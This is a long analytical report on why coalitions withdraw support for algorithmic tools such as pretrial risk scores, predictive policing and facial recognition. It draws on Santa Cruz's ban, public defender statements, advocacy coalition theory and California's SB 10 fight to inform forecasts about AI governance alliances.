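# How coalitions reverse their support for algorithmic tools, and what the reversals predict for AI governance

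## What counts as a reversal of support?

In 2011, Santa Cruz, California, began testing predictive policing, which uses software to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. In June 2020, its city council voted unanimously to ban the practice. It was the first U.S. city to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*.

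Police departments, courts and welfare agencies adopted algorithmic tools, meaning formulas or software that turn records about people and places into a score, a forecast or a match. Reform groups and foundations promoted the tools, and companies sold them. Between 2017 and 2022, many buyers, promoters and sellers withdrew their support, and a few later restored it. Their record is relevant to the current fight over AI regulation, in which companies, parties, governments and advocates have formed alliances and nobody knows how long the members will stay. But a tool can also disappear without anyone changing their mind, so "reversal" needs a fairly strict definition.

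### The three tools

A pretrial risk tool is a scoring formula that estimates whether an accused person, if released, will miss court or be arrested again. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a common American example, uses nine facts about a person's age, current charges and record. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the points for these facts become two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a flag for the risk of a violent arrest. Judges consider the scores, along with a local table that matches scores to conditions, when they decide whether to release someone and on what conditions.

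Predictive policing relies mostly on historical crime records. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) separates place-based tools, which forecast where and when crime is likely to cluster, from person-based tools, which usually list the people at highest risk of committing a crime or becoming a victim of one. Police use the output to decide where to patrol or whom to focus on, but the software does not recommend what officers should do once they get there.

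Facial recognition software finds the face in a photo or video frame, converts it to a numerical template and scores how similar that template is to others. In an investigation, police typically search a database of arrest or driver's licence photos and get back a list of candidates to follow up as leads. The same method can match faces live on camera, or check one person against one stored image, as when a prison employee enters a secure area.

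The Department of Justice calls pretrial formulas and crime maps "AI", though it acknowledges that AI in criminal justice still consists mostly of conventional statistics. *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026) also calls them AI, and treats the early prediction tools as case studies in how the justice system adopts technology. Not everyone would use that label, but for a study of who supports a tool and who stops, it matters less than how people argued over these formulas. They argued about accuracy, bias, secrecy and who gets to decide, much as they now do about AI.

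### Degrees of reversal

A coalition is a set of organisations and officials who share policy goals and coordinate over time to reach them. One small coalition consists of the National Legal Aid & Defender Association (NLADA), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, Gideon's Promise, the American Council of Chief Defenders and the National Association for Public Defense. All five represent or train defence lawyers, and they took a joint position on pretrial risk tools in 2017 and revised it together in 2019. Members usually give up a tool more readily than a goal, so a group can stop supporting a tool and stay in the coalition.

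An organisation reverses its support for a tool when it withdraws support it had given publicly, whether by speaking in favour of the tool, selling it or using it. Santa Cruz qualifies because its police had used predictive policing for years before the city turned against the practice. Private doubts do not qualify, and neither does an objection from someone who had never taken a side.

In a full reversal, an organisation comes to oppose what it once supported. The clearest case is the Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had encouraged courts to adopt pretrial risk tools. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) states "We were wrong" and opposes the tools.

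In a partial reversal, the organisation moves from endorsement to conditional support or neutrality. The five defence groups did this in 2019, when they made their support depend on the views of local defenders and affected communities.

A quiet exit happens when an organisation stops using or selling a tool without declaring it wrong. Santa Cruz is an example of this too, because its police suspended predictive policing in 2017, three years before the ban. *Californian city could be the first USA municipality to ban predictive policing* (Society for Computers and Law, 2020) attributes the suspension to a sense that the practice was no longer particularly effective.

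A return is a restoration of support or use after a reversal. EFF, a digital rights group, listed New Orleans among the cities that banned predictive policing and some forms of biometric surveillance soon after Santa Cruz did. In 2022, New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again for certain serious crimes.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and the Santa Cruz ban is a borderline case. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, called the ban "ironclad". That seems too strong, because *Chapter 9.85* (2020) of the city's code lets the council approve predictive policing by resolution if it finds that the technology is supported by validated and peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. It still makes more sense to call the ban a full reversal than support under very demanding conditions,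 since the city prohibits the tool today and anyone who wants it back has to make the case. The Pretrial Justice Institute went further and rejected risk tools "regardless of their science, brand, or age". A better tool might therefore win approval in Santa Cruz but would not meet the institute's objection.

### What a reversal is not

New opposition is easy to mistake for a reversal. In *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2018) announced a shared statement criticising pretrial risk tools as a substitute for ending money bail. A signatory had reversed only if it had backed the tools before, which has to be checked name by name. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which had supported the development of such tools, responded on 31 July by reaffirming their value. The statement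 therefore shows that many organisations opposed the tools, but not that any had stopped supporting them.

Court orders are different again, because they can end a tool while the officials who chose it still want it. Arkansas used an algorithm called RUGS to set hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Many disabled people lost hours, and one of them could not get an explanation from anyone in the state. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) recounts that state officials resisted the campaign against the algorithm, and that its use ended only after a state court invalidated it. The end of its use is therefore not evidence that the officials stopped supporting it.

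Johnson and colleagues define "abandonment" as a decision by those with authority over a system to stop developing or using it because of actual or potential harms. Unlike reversal, abandonment includes decisions required by law and tools that were never finished, but it excludes organisations that only argued for a tool. The Pretrial Justice Institute, for example, ran no courts and had no power to stop a tool's use, yet its change of position was a clear reversal.

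The last case is ordinary contract expiry, which can look the same from outside as a quiet exit. A city may let a software licence lapse because the price went up or because another vendor offers much the same thing. A reasonable test is whether the agency could have kept the tool and whether it replaced it with something similar. A police department that swaps one crime-forecasting product for another has only changed supplier. It has made a quiet exit if it could afford to renew but instead went back to planning patrols without forecasts. If the records don't show which happened, the case should count as unknown.

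These distinctions matter because each kind of event predicts something different. Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI company that has endorsed a safety bill will still back it in a year. The Arkansas case is nearly useless here, because it shows how courts treat agencies that can't explain their decisions. A wave of new opponents is some evidence of the pressure the company may face, but not of how it will respond. Only the record of past supporters who faced similar pressure, including those who held firm, is much help in predicting its response.

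*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that governments or suppliers had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The number of true reversals is probably well below 61. The researchers coded 18 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, where there may have been no earlier support to withdraw, though they caution that some of the police forces concerned may already have tried facial recognition through outside suppliers. Legal action figured in 19 cases and procurement or ownership in 6, and these can end a system without a change in support. One cannot simply subtract these figures from 61, because a case can have several causes and a lawsuit can also persuade an agency to give up before a judge rules.

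The list also doesn't show how often systems are cancelled, because Redden and colleagues searched only for cancelled systems and left out those that survived criticism. Of the 40 cases Johnson and colleagues studied, organisations had abandoned 24 and were still using 16. The researchers chose these cases partly for variety and for how much public documentation they could find, so the 60% abandoned is not an estimate of how likely abandonment is in general.

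### Who reverses

The six kinds of actor in these cases give support in different ways. Advocacy groups such as the Pretrial Justice Institute argue for a tool and advise others to adopt it. Professional bodies issue standards and joint statements. Foundations pay for development and research, agencies use the tools, vendors sell them, and legislators authorise or prohibit them.

The difference affects how much an organization risks by reversing its support. An advocacy group that changes its mind risks some embarrassment and perhaps some funding, while a vendor may be giving up its main product. Vendors are therefore likely to resist longest, and to look for ways to agree with critics without withdrawing anything. PredPol, whose software Santa Cruz had used, backed the city's ordinance. But its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the Los Angeles Times that the company was confident its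 software was free of racial bias and so met the ordinance's conditions. Supporting a ban on these terms does not count as a reversal.

Professional bodies are also hard to classify because they often welcome criticism without changing their recommendations. NAPSA, the national association of pretrial services agencies, applauded new research on racial disparities in pretrial tools but continued to recommend tools that are transparent, not-for-profit and locally validated. This counts as continued support. The record should include such cases alongside the reversals, because without them it would be impossible to tell how the organisations that withdrew support differed from those that kept it.

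An organisation can reverse its position without any of its members changing their minds. The broadcaster KQED dates the end of predictive policing in Santa Cruz to the arrival of a new police chief, Andy Mills, in 2017. The department changed its position, but it's not obvious that anyone in it did. If new leaders account for many reversals, a forecaster should watch elections and appointments at least as closely as arguments.

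### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each organisation:

1. What did it say or do before?
2. What did it say or do afterwards?
3. What came between?
4. Did the change last?

In May 2017, for example, the five defence groups issued a statement, which the National Association for Public Defense published as *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. In it they "strongly endorse" validated tools "in all jurisdictions" and call them a necessary component of a fair system. Even then, their support was conditional on safeguards, including a role for defence lawyers in choosing the tool.

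The same five groups gave weaker support in their updated *Joint Statement* (2019). They backed a tool only where local defence lawyers and affected communities provided evidence that it would reduce unnecessary detention and help to eliminate bias. They removed the word "necessary" from the sentence about a fair system, and added that courts should use the scores to find the least restrictive conditions of release and never to justify detention.

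The groups explained in a footnote that, in the interim, people had raised "many thoughtful concerns" about racial disparities, and that some local defenders thought they could win fairer reform without the tools. There is little evidence on whether the reversal lasted. The NLADA's page for the *Joint Statement on Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2019) still directs readers to the 2019 text. This suggests that the association has not returned to its earlier position, but the page may simply be out of date.

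The third question is the hardest, since many things happen between any two statements. The trigger is the event or pressure that best explains why a reversal came when it did, and the organisation's own explanation is only one piece of evidence. Johnson and colleagues worked from public documents and suspected that organisations had other reasons they did not give, such as shareholder pressure or financial projections. Redden and colleagues recorded government doubts about effectiveness in 31 of their 61 cases and criticism or protest from civil society in 26. An agency facing both might well prefer to cite effectiveness, which sounds like good management, rather than admit that it had given in to protesters.

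The reasons people give for a reversal can also change later. The Society for Computers and Law traced the 2017 suspension in Santa Cruz to doubts about whether the software worked. In June 2020, a month after the killing of George Floyd, Mills told the council that predictive policing put officers in conflict with communities. Both explanations could be true, but they point to different triggers, and the later one came when it was much easier to give. A statement deserves more weight when it dates from the decision itself or goes against the speaker's interests. The Pretrial Justice Institute's admission that it had heard the objections about three years earlier and failed to listen is more persuasive than a more flattering account would have been.

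## Why do members of a policy coalition rarely change sides?

The Pretrial Justice Institute took about three years to act on objections it had already heard. That delay roughly fits the advocacy coalition framework, a theory of policy-making that the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. They argued that people who spend years fighting over a policy interpret new information through the beliefs they already hold and work with allies who share those beliefs. Criticism of a tool therefore tends to come from people its supporters already discount.

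### Three layers of belief

Weible and Nohrstedt's *The advocacy coalition framework* starts from the premise that people have a limited ability to process information and cope by relying on beliefs at three levels. Deep core beliefs are general values, such as how much liberty to give up for public order. Policy core beliefs are basic views of what policy in one field should achieve. Secondary beliefs are narrower and include views about which instrument best serves the goal. A bail reformer might think that the state should be slow to lock anyone up (deep core), that courts should jail fewer people before trial (policy core) and that a risk score would help judges do it (secondary).

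In this theory, coalition members share goals, called policy core beliefs, which make it easier for them to work together, whether they are exchanging information or carrying out joint plans. Fear also holds them together. Members are prone to the "devil shift", which means they exaggerate both the power and the malice of their opponents, partly because people remember losses better than gains. A member who sees opponents this way won't readily admit that a tool has failed if the admission would help the other side.

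One of the theory's hypotheses is that the line-up of allies and opponents in a major controversy stays fairly stable for about a decade. Another is that people give up secondary beliefs before they admit any weakness in their policy core beliefs.

The decade hypothesis applies only where policy core beliefs are in dispute, so it doesn't imply that allies will agree about a particular instrument for ten years. It is also partly true by definition, because if shared goals define a coalition, an organisation that keeps its goals hasn't left. The hypothesis about secondary beliefs has a similar weakness, since anyone can call a belief secondary after a group has given it up. The theory yields a real prediction only if someone classifies beliefs as policy core or secondary before the group changes its position.

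### Stability and defection

In 1991, Jenkins-Smith, Gilbert St. Clair and Brian Woods published an early study of coalition stability and defection. Weible and Nohrstedt list it among six studies with mixed results. Across the six, some members stayed in their coalitions and others defected. The other five studies dealt with offshore energy, Lake Tahoe, Californian water, car pollution and Poland's environmental policy. Members therefore tend to stay in their coalitions, with exceptions, but much of this evidence comes from environmental politics, not from courts or police.

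The age of a field probably also affects how stable its coalitions are. In the Lake Tahoe study, which covers 1964 to 1985, a vague consensus turned into clearly separate coalitions. Researchers know little about how new fields split into stable camps (Garic 2025, *A Three-Stage Model of the Maturation of Nascent Policy Subsystems*). Algorithmic tools in courts were still fairly new in 2017, and AI regulation is newer. Organisations in a new field may not yet know who their allies are, so we should not assume that their coalitions will stay stable for ten years.

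### Four routes to policy change

If coalitions mostly hold still, something else has to explain why policy changes. The theory has four routes:

1. An external event, which happens outside the field or its territory. A recession could be one for prison policy.
2. An internal event, such as a failure of the policy itself. People assign blame more readily after these.
3. Learning, meaning a lasting change in what people think or intend as a result of experience.
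4. A negotiated agreement. The likeliest cause is a "hurting stalemate", in which both sides find the status quo unacceptable and neither has anywhere else to take its case.

None of the four routes to policy change is enough without a coalition that exploits the opportunity, and Weible and Nohrstedt concede that theorists know little about how coalitions do this. Nohrstedt and Weible acknowledge in a conference paper that most studies of the routes describe a single case and confirm one or more of them. This is fairly weak support, because the routes are so broad that a researcher looking back at almost any policy change could find at least one.

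Learning is the route closest to a change of mind. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected opponents to learn from each other mainly when conflict is moderate, because people pay little attention to a minor conflict and defend their existing positions in a severe one. They also expected good quantitative data to help, along with a professional forum prestigious enough that both sides have to attend. But a 2009 review of the research suggested that learning inside a coalition reinforces what members already believe, and it found mixed evidence on learning between coalitions. In Danish pharmacy policy, however, opponents learned from each other even about policy core beliefs, which the theory did not predict.

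### Insiders who make a new position safe

American conservatives' turn against mass incarceration is harder for the theory to explain, because being tough on crime looked more like a goal than a means to one. In the early 1990s, Republicans pushed for ever harsher penalties. By 2010, prominent conservatives were endorsing Right on Crime, a campaign to shrink the prison system.

Dagan and Teles (2014) argue in *How Unlikely Allies Can Roll Back America's Prison Boom* that tight state budgets don't explain the prison reforms. Texas passed a landmark reform in 2007, before the recession, while it had a healthy surplus. *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, in National Affairs, presents their argument at greater length. Texas prisons were over capacity, and analysts projected another 17,000 inmates within five years. The state could afford to build more cells, but the legislature instead put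 about $241 million into addiction treatment and other programmes meant to keep people from returning to prison.

Changes in the politics of crime are part of the explanation. Crime had fallen since the early 1990s, voters worried about it less, and Democrats had shown that they could be just as harsh, so crime was no longer a winning issue for Republicans. No major group within the party opposed a change either. These conditions made a change possible, but trusted insiders were still needed to bring it about.

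Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon, served seven months in federal prison after Watergate and founded an evangelical prison ministry in 1976. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly, served 25 months after an FBI sting and then ran the ministry's policy work. Their records on issues such as abortion and tax were so conventionally conservative that nobody could dismiss them as secret liberals.

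In 1993, the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist urged conservatives to replace the Cold War with crime as an election issue. He later accepted the new ideas partly because he heard them from David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," Norquist said. Each recruit made the next one easier to win, as in threshold models of cascades, where people change position once enough others have. The Pew Charitable Trusts and other outside funders paid for expertise and for conservative advocates, but they largely let the conservatives choose the arguments and did not publicize their own role.

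None of these people had to give up their belief in small government or Christian redemption. They came to see prisons as another wasteful government programme, whereas earlier conservatives had exempted prisons from their usual suspicion of the state. This partly fits the framework, because their position on a policy changed while their deep values did not. But the policy was more than a technical detail, and the leading reformers were not experts on sentencing. Who was speaking seems to have mattered at least as much as any new data, and the framework's hypotheses about learning barely cover this influence.

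In *Are Conservatives Really Ready for Comprehensive Criminal Justice Reform?*, a review of the two authors' book *Prison Break*, Smith thought they had taken conservatives too much at their word about their conversion. If Republicans were punitive while it won votes and relented when voters lost interest, then a rise in crime should make them punitive again, and even fear of crime might be enough. Smith cited a Gallup poll that found Americans more worried about crime than at any time in 15 years, although crime rates had fallen sharply. The National Affairs article similarly ends by warning that spikes in violent crime or Donald Trump's populism could bring a backlash.

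The Texas surplus is good evidence that legislators weren't merely saving money, but it doesn't show what they would have done if reform had lost them votes. Colson and Nolan took up the cause when it was deeply unpopular, so they would probably have stuck with it. There is more reason to doubt that the politicians who joined once it was safe would have done the same.

### Keeping the ally and dropping the policy

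David Karol (2009) starts from a politician's allies rather than beliefs. He sees a party as a coalition, managed by politicians, of groups that care intensely about particular issues. In an interview for Daily Kos' *The Downballot*, he described three ways a party's position changes.

Sometimes a group already allied with a party changes its demands. In the 1970s, American trade unions began to see imports as a threat to jobs and stopped supporting free trade. Many Democrats close to the unions changed position too, usually quickly, and could still say that they stood for working people. Sometimes a new group joins the party, and politicians adapt gradually as it gains strength. This happened with abortion and gay rights. On some issues, no organised group cares much, so politicians can experiment. Republicans did this in the late 1970s, when they stopped insisting on a balanced budget before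 tax cuts. Wilson notes in a review of the book that positions on these "groupless" issues are more volatile.

Earlier researchers argued that sitting politicians seldom change their positions because they fear looking unprincipled, and that parties shift when new members replace old ones. Karol (2023), in *How Does Party Position Change Happen?*, tested this on gay rights by tracking which members of Congress co-sponsored the main anti-discrimination bill. Karol divides the rise in a party's support into three parts: sitting members who signed on, newcomers who differed from the members they replaced, and changes in the size of the party's delegation.

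Between 1975 and 1992, the share of House Democrats who co-sponsored the bill rose by 30.8 percentage points. Sitting members who changed position accounted for 22.6 of those points, or 73%. For a narrower employment bill, from 1993 to 2004, such members accounted for 58% of the change in the House and 57% in the Senate.

The later figures somewhat overstate sitting members' contribution. In the Senate, replacement added 23.9 points and changes of position only 19.4. Changes of position account for more than half of the net rise only because changes in the delegation's size subtracted 8.9 points. But the method also assumes, implausibly, that members who left Congress would never have changed their minds, which lowers the estimate of how much changes of position contributed. Sitting members seem to have produced a large part of the shift, though perhaps not always most of it.

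A few members who change sides can decide the outcome. In 2010, the Senate voted to end the ban on openly gay people in the military. Seven of the senators who supported repeal had backed the ban in 1993. The motion to close debate needed 60 votes and got 63, so it would have failed if four of the seven had kept their old position.

Karol's account and the framework both suggest that most alliances would survive a change of policy, but their predictions differ when an ally changes its goals. A member who is in the coalition because of its beliefs should then resist or leave, while one who needs the ally's votes or money should follow. The evidence comes from politicians, who have to win elections, and may not apply well to advocacy groups. But these groups also need to keep their donors and members.

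### Where money comes in

Researchers using the framework have mostly studied beliefs about the good of society, and critics have long complained that they neglect self-interest. One of the framework's hypotheses does concern self-interest. It is that leaders of groups with a cause are less free in what they say than leaders of groups with a material stake.

*Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (Pechmann and Hinkel, 2026) proposes building self-interest into the theory. It distinguishes purposive beliefs, about long-term benefits to society, from material beliefs, about short-term benefits to the actor or its group, such as income or political influence. The paper studies German policy on the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of Second World War munitions on the seabed in the country's waters. For years, the authorities removed them only when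 there was an immediate danger.

Pechmann and Hinkel used interviews and documents to follow the dispute from 2000 to 2021. At first, a single coalition defended the status quo, and material interests helped keep it in place. Rival coalitions then formed, but eventually the old coalitions dissolved and new actors arrived. Financial and political interests aligned with environmental goals, so actors driven by either could campaign for systematic clearance. Pechmann and Hinkel also found that both kinds of actor could be constrained on beliefs of their own type and freer on beliefs of the other type. By that logic, a company can talk easily about the public good but has trouble conceding anything about its product.

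This fix is sensible, but if self-interest counts as one more kind of belief, almost any move by any organisation fits the theory. A single case also can't show whether the clearance campaign needed both motives or whether the prospect of contracts would have been enough.

Earlier policy can also create interests. *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* examines German energy policy from 1983 to 2013 and attributes the growth and decline of coalitions to the effects of the policies. Something similar could happen with an algorithmic tool. Once an agency adopts one, it has a vendor with revenue to protect and perhaps a few staff whose jobs depend on the tool, none of whom were involved when the debate began.

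### Rival predictions

If support for a tool is a secondary belief, we would expect a group that drops it to justify the change by the same goal as before, keep most of its allies, and change its position after evidence or experience that the tool was failing. The five defence groups fit this pattern well, since they weakened their support for pretrial risk tools together. But it would have been hard to tell in advance that this support was secondary, because the word "necessary" in their 2017 statement made it sound like a core belief.

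If self-interest is the better explanation, members should change sides when their money or votes are at stake. Vendors would support a product until it stopped selling or started to damage the rest of their business. Elected officials would drop a tool when it became unpopular and bring it back when voters grew afraid of crime, whether or not anyone had improved it.

Principle and interest often favor the same position, so many cases can't distinguish between these explanations. Cases where the two conflict are more informative, such as a company that gives up a profitable product or a mayor who keeps an unpopular one. Timing also helps, because a reversal soon after a critical study, with no election or budget cut near, suggests learning, while one just after an election, when the evidence hasn't changed, suggests that votes were the reason.

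It is also unclear whether support for a tool is only a secondary belief. *Instruments as Belief-Driven Entities* argues that policymakers attach values to the instruments they choose, and that the levels of belief may not form a strict hierarchy. An advocacy group may also adopt a tool as a means to an end and later reject it on principle, as the Pretrial Justice Institute did. Groups that reject a tool on principle will probably stay away even if it improves, while those that leave because it performed badly or became unpopular are much more likely to return.

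## How did reformers come to oppose the pretrial risk tools they had promoted?

Reformers promoted pretrial risk tools mainly to end money bail, in which a court sets a sum that an accused person must put up to go home before trial. People who can't raise it pay a bail agent a non-refundable fee or stay in jail. California's agents collected about $560 million in fees in 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020). An analysis by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2017) quotes a state senator who put the state's median bail at $50,000, five times the national figure.

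Judges who gave up money bail would need another way to decide whom to release, and a risk score seemed better than instinct. The Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the heads of the state courts, endorsed risk assessment in 2013, according to the Pretrial Justice Center for Courts' *Advancing Legal and Evidence-based Pretrial Practices*. In *The State of Pretrial Justice in America* (2017), the Pretrial Justice Institute expected a well-made tool to supply "statistical proof that the vast majority of arrested people can be released", so that judges could let most people go without asking for money.

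The institute also graded the states, awarding four points for widespread use of validated tools, two for a low rate of pretrial detention, one for eliminating secured money bail, and a bonus point for combining full use of tools with no money bail. New Jersey, which had introduced a tool and nearly abolished money bail, got the only A. Five points earned a B, so Arizona and Kentucky got Bs with money bail still in place, although the institute called eliminating it the most crucial of the three measures. In practice, the institute had begun to count using a tool as an achievement in itself. A quarter of Americans lived where courts used a validated tool, up from about 10% four years earlier, but fewer than 3% lived where money bail had been eliminated.

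The five defence groups reasoned in much the same way in May 2017. In the text the National Association for Public Defense published, they cited New Jersey's high release rate and a finding from Kentucky that black and white defendants with the same risk level did about equally well on release. They already knew that critics expected the tools to reproduce racial bias, but they wrote that such concerns "should not be used to deter the use" of risk assessment, only to guide how courts introduced and monitored it. So they didn't later change their position simply because they heard the objection for the first time.

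### More than 100 groups object

On 30 July 2018, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights announced a statement signed by more than 100 organisations. The signatories wanted courts to end money bail and jail far fewer people before trial, without using risk tools. They argued mainly that biased policing produces biased arrest records, so a formula that relies on those records makes black and Hispanic people look riskier than white people.

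The signatories also set conditions for places that used the tools anyway, including community input, independent validation and a right to challenge the algorithm in court, according to Route Fifty's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Come Under Fire From Civil Rights Groups* (2018). This fallback let groups with different views sign the same document. Mark Houldin of the Defender Association of Philadelphia spoke of "carefully limited circumstances" in which a tool might reduce jailing, while Myaisha Hayes of the Center for Media Justice thought such tools would "always disadvantage communities of color".

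The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund, which pays bail for people who can't afford it, offered its own experience as evidence against risk tools. New York City's tool had rated 88% of the fund's clients as moderate or high risk and not recommended them for release, yet 95% of the clients made all their court dates. This is not a clean test of the tool, because the fund's clients may have had help, such as phone reminders, that other defendants did not get.

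Two large funders of pretrial reform, the MacArthur Foundation and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, did not sign. The Arnold Foundation accepted most of the conditions but rejected the conclusion. It pointed out that judges can ignore a score, and said it had launched a national project to spread its own tool, the PSA.

The bail industry was quick to use the dispute. Its trade group, the American Bail Coalition, issued a response that the civil rights groups regarded as a complete misreading of their views. They replied in the Leadership Conference Education Fund's *Here's Our Stance on Pretrial Justice System Reform*: "When it comes to monetary bail, we take a position of abolition."

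### What the public defenders changed

Eight months later, the five defence groups (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA) rewrote their endorsement. They kept most of the structure of the 2017 text, so readers can compare the two versions clause by clause.

| Subject | May 2017 | March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Where courts should use a tool | "in all jurisdictions" | Where input from local defenders and affected communities shows that it will help |
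| Place in a fair system | "a necessary component" | "a component" |
| Racial bias | A fair system with a tool "eliminates" it | The tool will "help to eliminate" it |
| Concerns about bias | Should guide use, and should not deter it | Should guide use |
| Evidence of success | Examples from Washington DC, New Jersey, Colorado, Oregon and Kentucky | No examples |
| Who helps choose the tool | Defence lawyers "must" | Local defenders and affected communities "should" |
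| Scores and detention | No specific limit on scores | Courts should not use scores "to justify detention" |
| Hearing to detain someone | The state must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence | The same standard, with release presumed if the state fails to meet it |

The most important change, in the first row, meant that a defender in one county could support a tool while a colleague in the next county fought it, and both would be following the national position. This was probably also a way to keep the groups' members united. Philadelphia's defenders, for example, had helped launch the July 2018 statement.

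Oddly, the groups also softened the safeguards, changing most instances of "must" to "should". Their deletion of the examples is more informative. They still credited the tools with a "critical role" in some places, but no longer cited any of those places as evidence.

### California's SB 10

In California, a coalition broke apart just as it was about to win. State senator Bob Hertzberg introduced Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) in December 2016. Its nine sponsors were:

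- the ACLU of California
- the Anti-Recidivism Coalition
- the California Public Defenders Association
- Californians for Safety and Justice
- the Ella Baker Center for Human Rights
- the Essie Justice Group
- SEIU California, a union
- Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community group that supports families with relatives in jail
- the Western Center on Law & Poverty

Bail agents and several law enforcement associations opposed the bill.

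The sponsors had accepted risk tools in a limited role. Under the version of the bill that the California Senate Committee on Public Safety analysed in April 2017, county staff would score most people after booking and recommend conditions of release. If a prosecutor asked to hold someone until trial, the judge could not consider the score and could order detention only on a few grounds, such as a violent felony where release would probably lead to serious injury. Courts could set money bail only at an amount the person could afford.

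Judges were unhappy with this. The Judicial Council of California (2017), which makes rules for the state's courts, had "very significant concerns", although it agreed in principle with risk assessment and with detaining high-risk people. Governor Jerry Brown had made his support conditional on the judges' support, according to The Appeal's *California could soon end money bail, but at what cost?*. In August 2018, Hertzberg replaced the bill's entire text.

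The new bill went further than the original by abolishing money bail, but it also gave courts much more power to detain people. Under the California Legislature's *Pretrial release or detention* (2018), most people arrested for misdemeanours would go home within 12 hours without a risk score. Staff would score almost everyone else, release most low-risk people and follow local court rules for those at medium risk. High-risk people would stay in jail at least until arraignment, their first appearance in court. If a prosecutor then sought detention until trial, the court would in many cases have to presume that no conditions of release would keep the public safe, unless the defence rebutted this.

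The ACLU of California withdrew its sponsorship and became neutral when Hertzberg announced the amendments. It praised him for a bill that would end the commercial bail industry, but wanted better data on racial bias, independent pretrial agencies and stronger due process. On 20 August, the day the Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 27, it came out against the bill. The directors of its three affiliates objected above all to an "overly broad presumption of preventative detention".

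Silicon Valley De-Bug also withdrew as a sponsor and asked Hertzberg to take its name off the bill. It had wanted to end money bail to get people out of jail, and it thought the new version might keep more of them in. Its letter cited Kenneth Humphrey, who had spent nearly a year in jail because he couldn't pay bail on a charge of stealing $5 and a bottle of cologne. De-Bug thought that under SB 10 he would probably have faced a presumption of detention.

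The California Public Defenders Association also dropped its support, as did California Attorneys for Criminal Justice, a defence lawyers' association that had backed the original bill. Smart Justice California, another former supporter, became neutral. Courthouse News reported that some law enforcement groups and the state's chief justice supported the rewritten bill. Brown signed it on 28 August.

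### Was the algorithm the problem?

Most of the new detention powers in SB 10 did not depend on an algorithm, though many accounts treat opposition to the law as a revolt against algorithms. The law listed 13 grounds that barred pretrial staff from releasing someone before arraignment, and only one was a high risk score. The others included a pending case, however minor, and a restraining order violation within the past five years. Under the enacted law, a high score triggered the presumption of detention only in combination with another factor, such as a recent conviction for a serious or violent felony, although The Appeal reported that a high score would be enough. A violent felony charge triggered the presumption without any score.

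Some organisations objected to only one of the two features, risk assessment and preventive detention. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, in a statement on 24 August 2018, applauded the requirement to use risk assessment but warned that the scope for preventive detention "could swallow the bill's good intentions". The ACLU of California didn't mention risk tools in either of its August statements. De-Bug objected to both features and thought each made the other worse. A biased score does much more harm when it is used to help decide whether someone goes home than when it affects only how often they have to check in with an officer.

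Human Rights Watch (2018) also objected to both, in a letter to legislators on 14 August. It is better classed as a consistent opponent of the tools, although The Appeal counted it among the groups that dropped their support. It was not on the committee's list of supporters in April 2017, and it had been advising against risk tools since July 2017.

The ACLU of California's withdrawal of support for SB 10 in 2018 clearly shows that it changed its position on the bill, but is only weak evidence that it changed its position on the tools. Its affiliates gave the tools more prominence in later explanations. By 2020, the Southern California affiliate was criticising SB 10 for replacing bail with "risk assessment tools that are racially and socioeconomically biased". The national ACLU had signed the July 2018 statement, and it publicly opposed the tools in March 2019.

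### Proposition 25

The bail industry forced a referendum on SB 10, Proposition 25, which kept the law from taking effect until voters decided in November 2020. A no vote would repeal the law. The no side included civil rights groups that wanted to abolish money bail, companies that profited from it, and more than two dozen sheriffs.

The alliance was awkward, as the official arguments in the California Secretary of State's *Prop 25* show. Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP, argued that computer models are good enough for recommending songs and films but hurt communities of colour when courts use them to decide who leaves jail. She and the head of a crime victims' group signed the same argument, which also included a warning that the law would put dangerous people back on the streets. Human Rights Watch (2020) asked for a no vote but said it opposed the bail industry's efforts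 to keep the old system.

The ACLU of Southern California opposed the measure, but the ACLU of Northern California stayed neutral. The northern affiliate considered SB 10 "deeply flawed" but feared that repeal would make it much harder to pass a better law against commercial bail. Both affiliates had the same objections to the law but disagreed about what would happen after a repeal.

Some of the original coalition still supported the measure. The president of Californians for Safety and Justice and an advocate from the Western Center on Law & Poverty signed official arguments for a yes vote, and VentureBeat listed the SEIU as a supporter. So at least three of the nine sponsors had withdrawn their support, and about as many remained.

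EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020) reports that 56% of voters rejected the law. An American Bar Association article attributes the defeat to an "unlikely marriage" between the bail industry and civil rights groups. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that voters were rejecting algorithms. Many had heard mainly that criminals would go free, and supporters of the measure also blamed its confusing wording and its place at the bottom of the ballot. Money alone doesn't explain the defeat well either. Local News Matters reported that the yes campaign outspent its opponents by $15 million to $8 million.

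Hertzberg blamed the industry and "a new batch of doubters" (the reporter's paraphrase) who had not been through the negotiations of 2017 and 2018. That explanation is incomplete, because the ACLU, De-Bug and the public defenders had been in the coalition from the start and left because they objected to what the negotiations produced.

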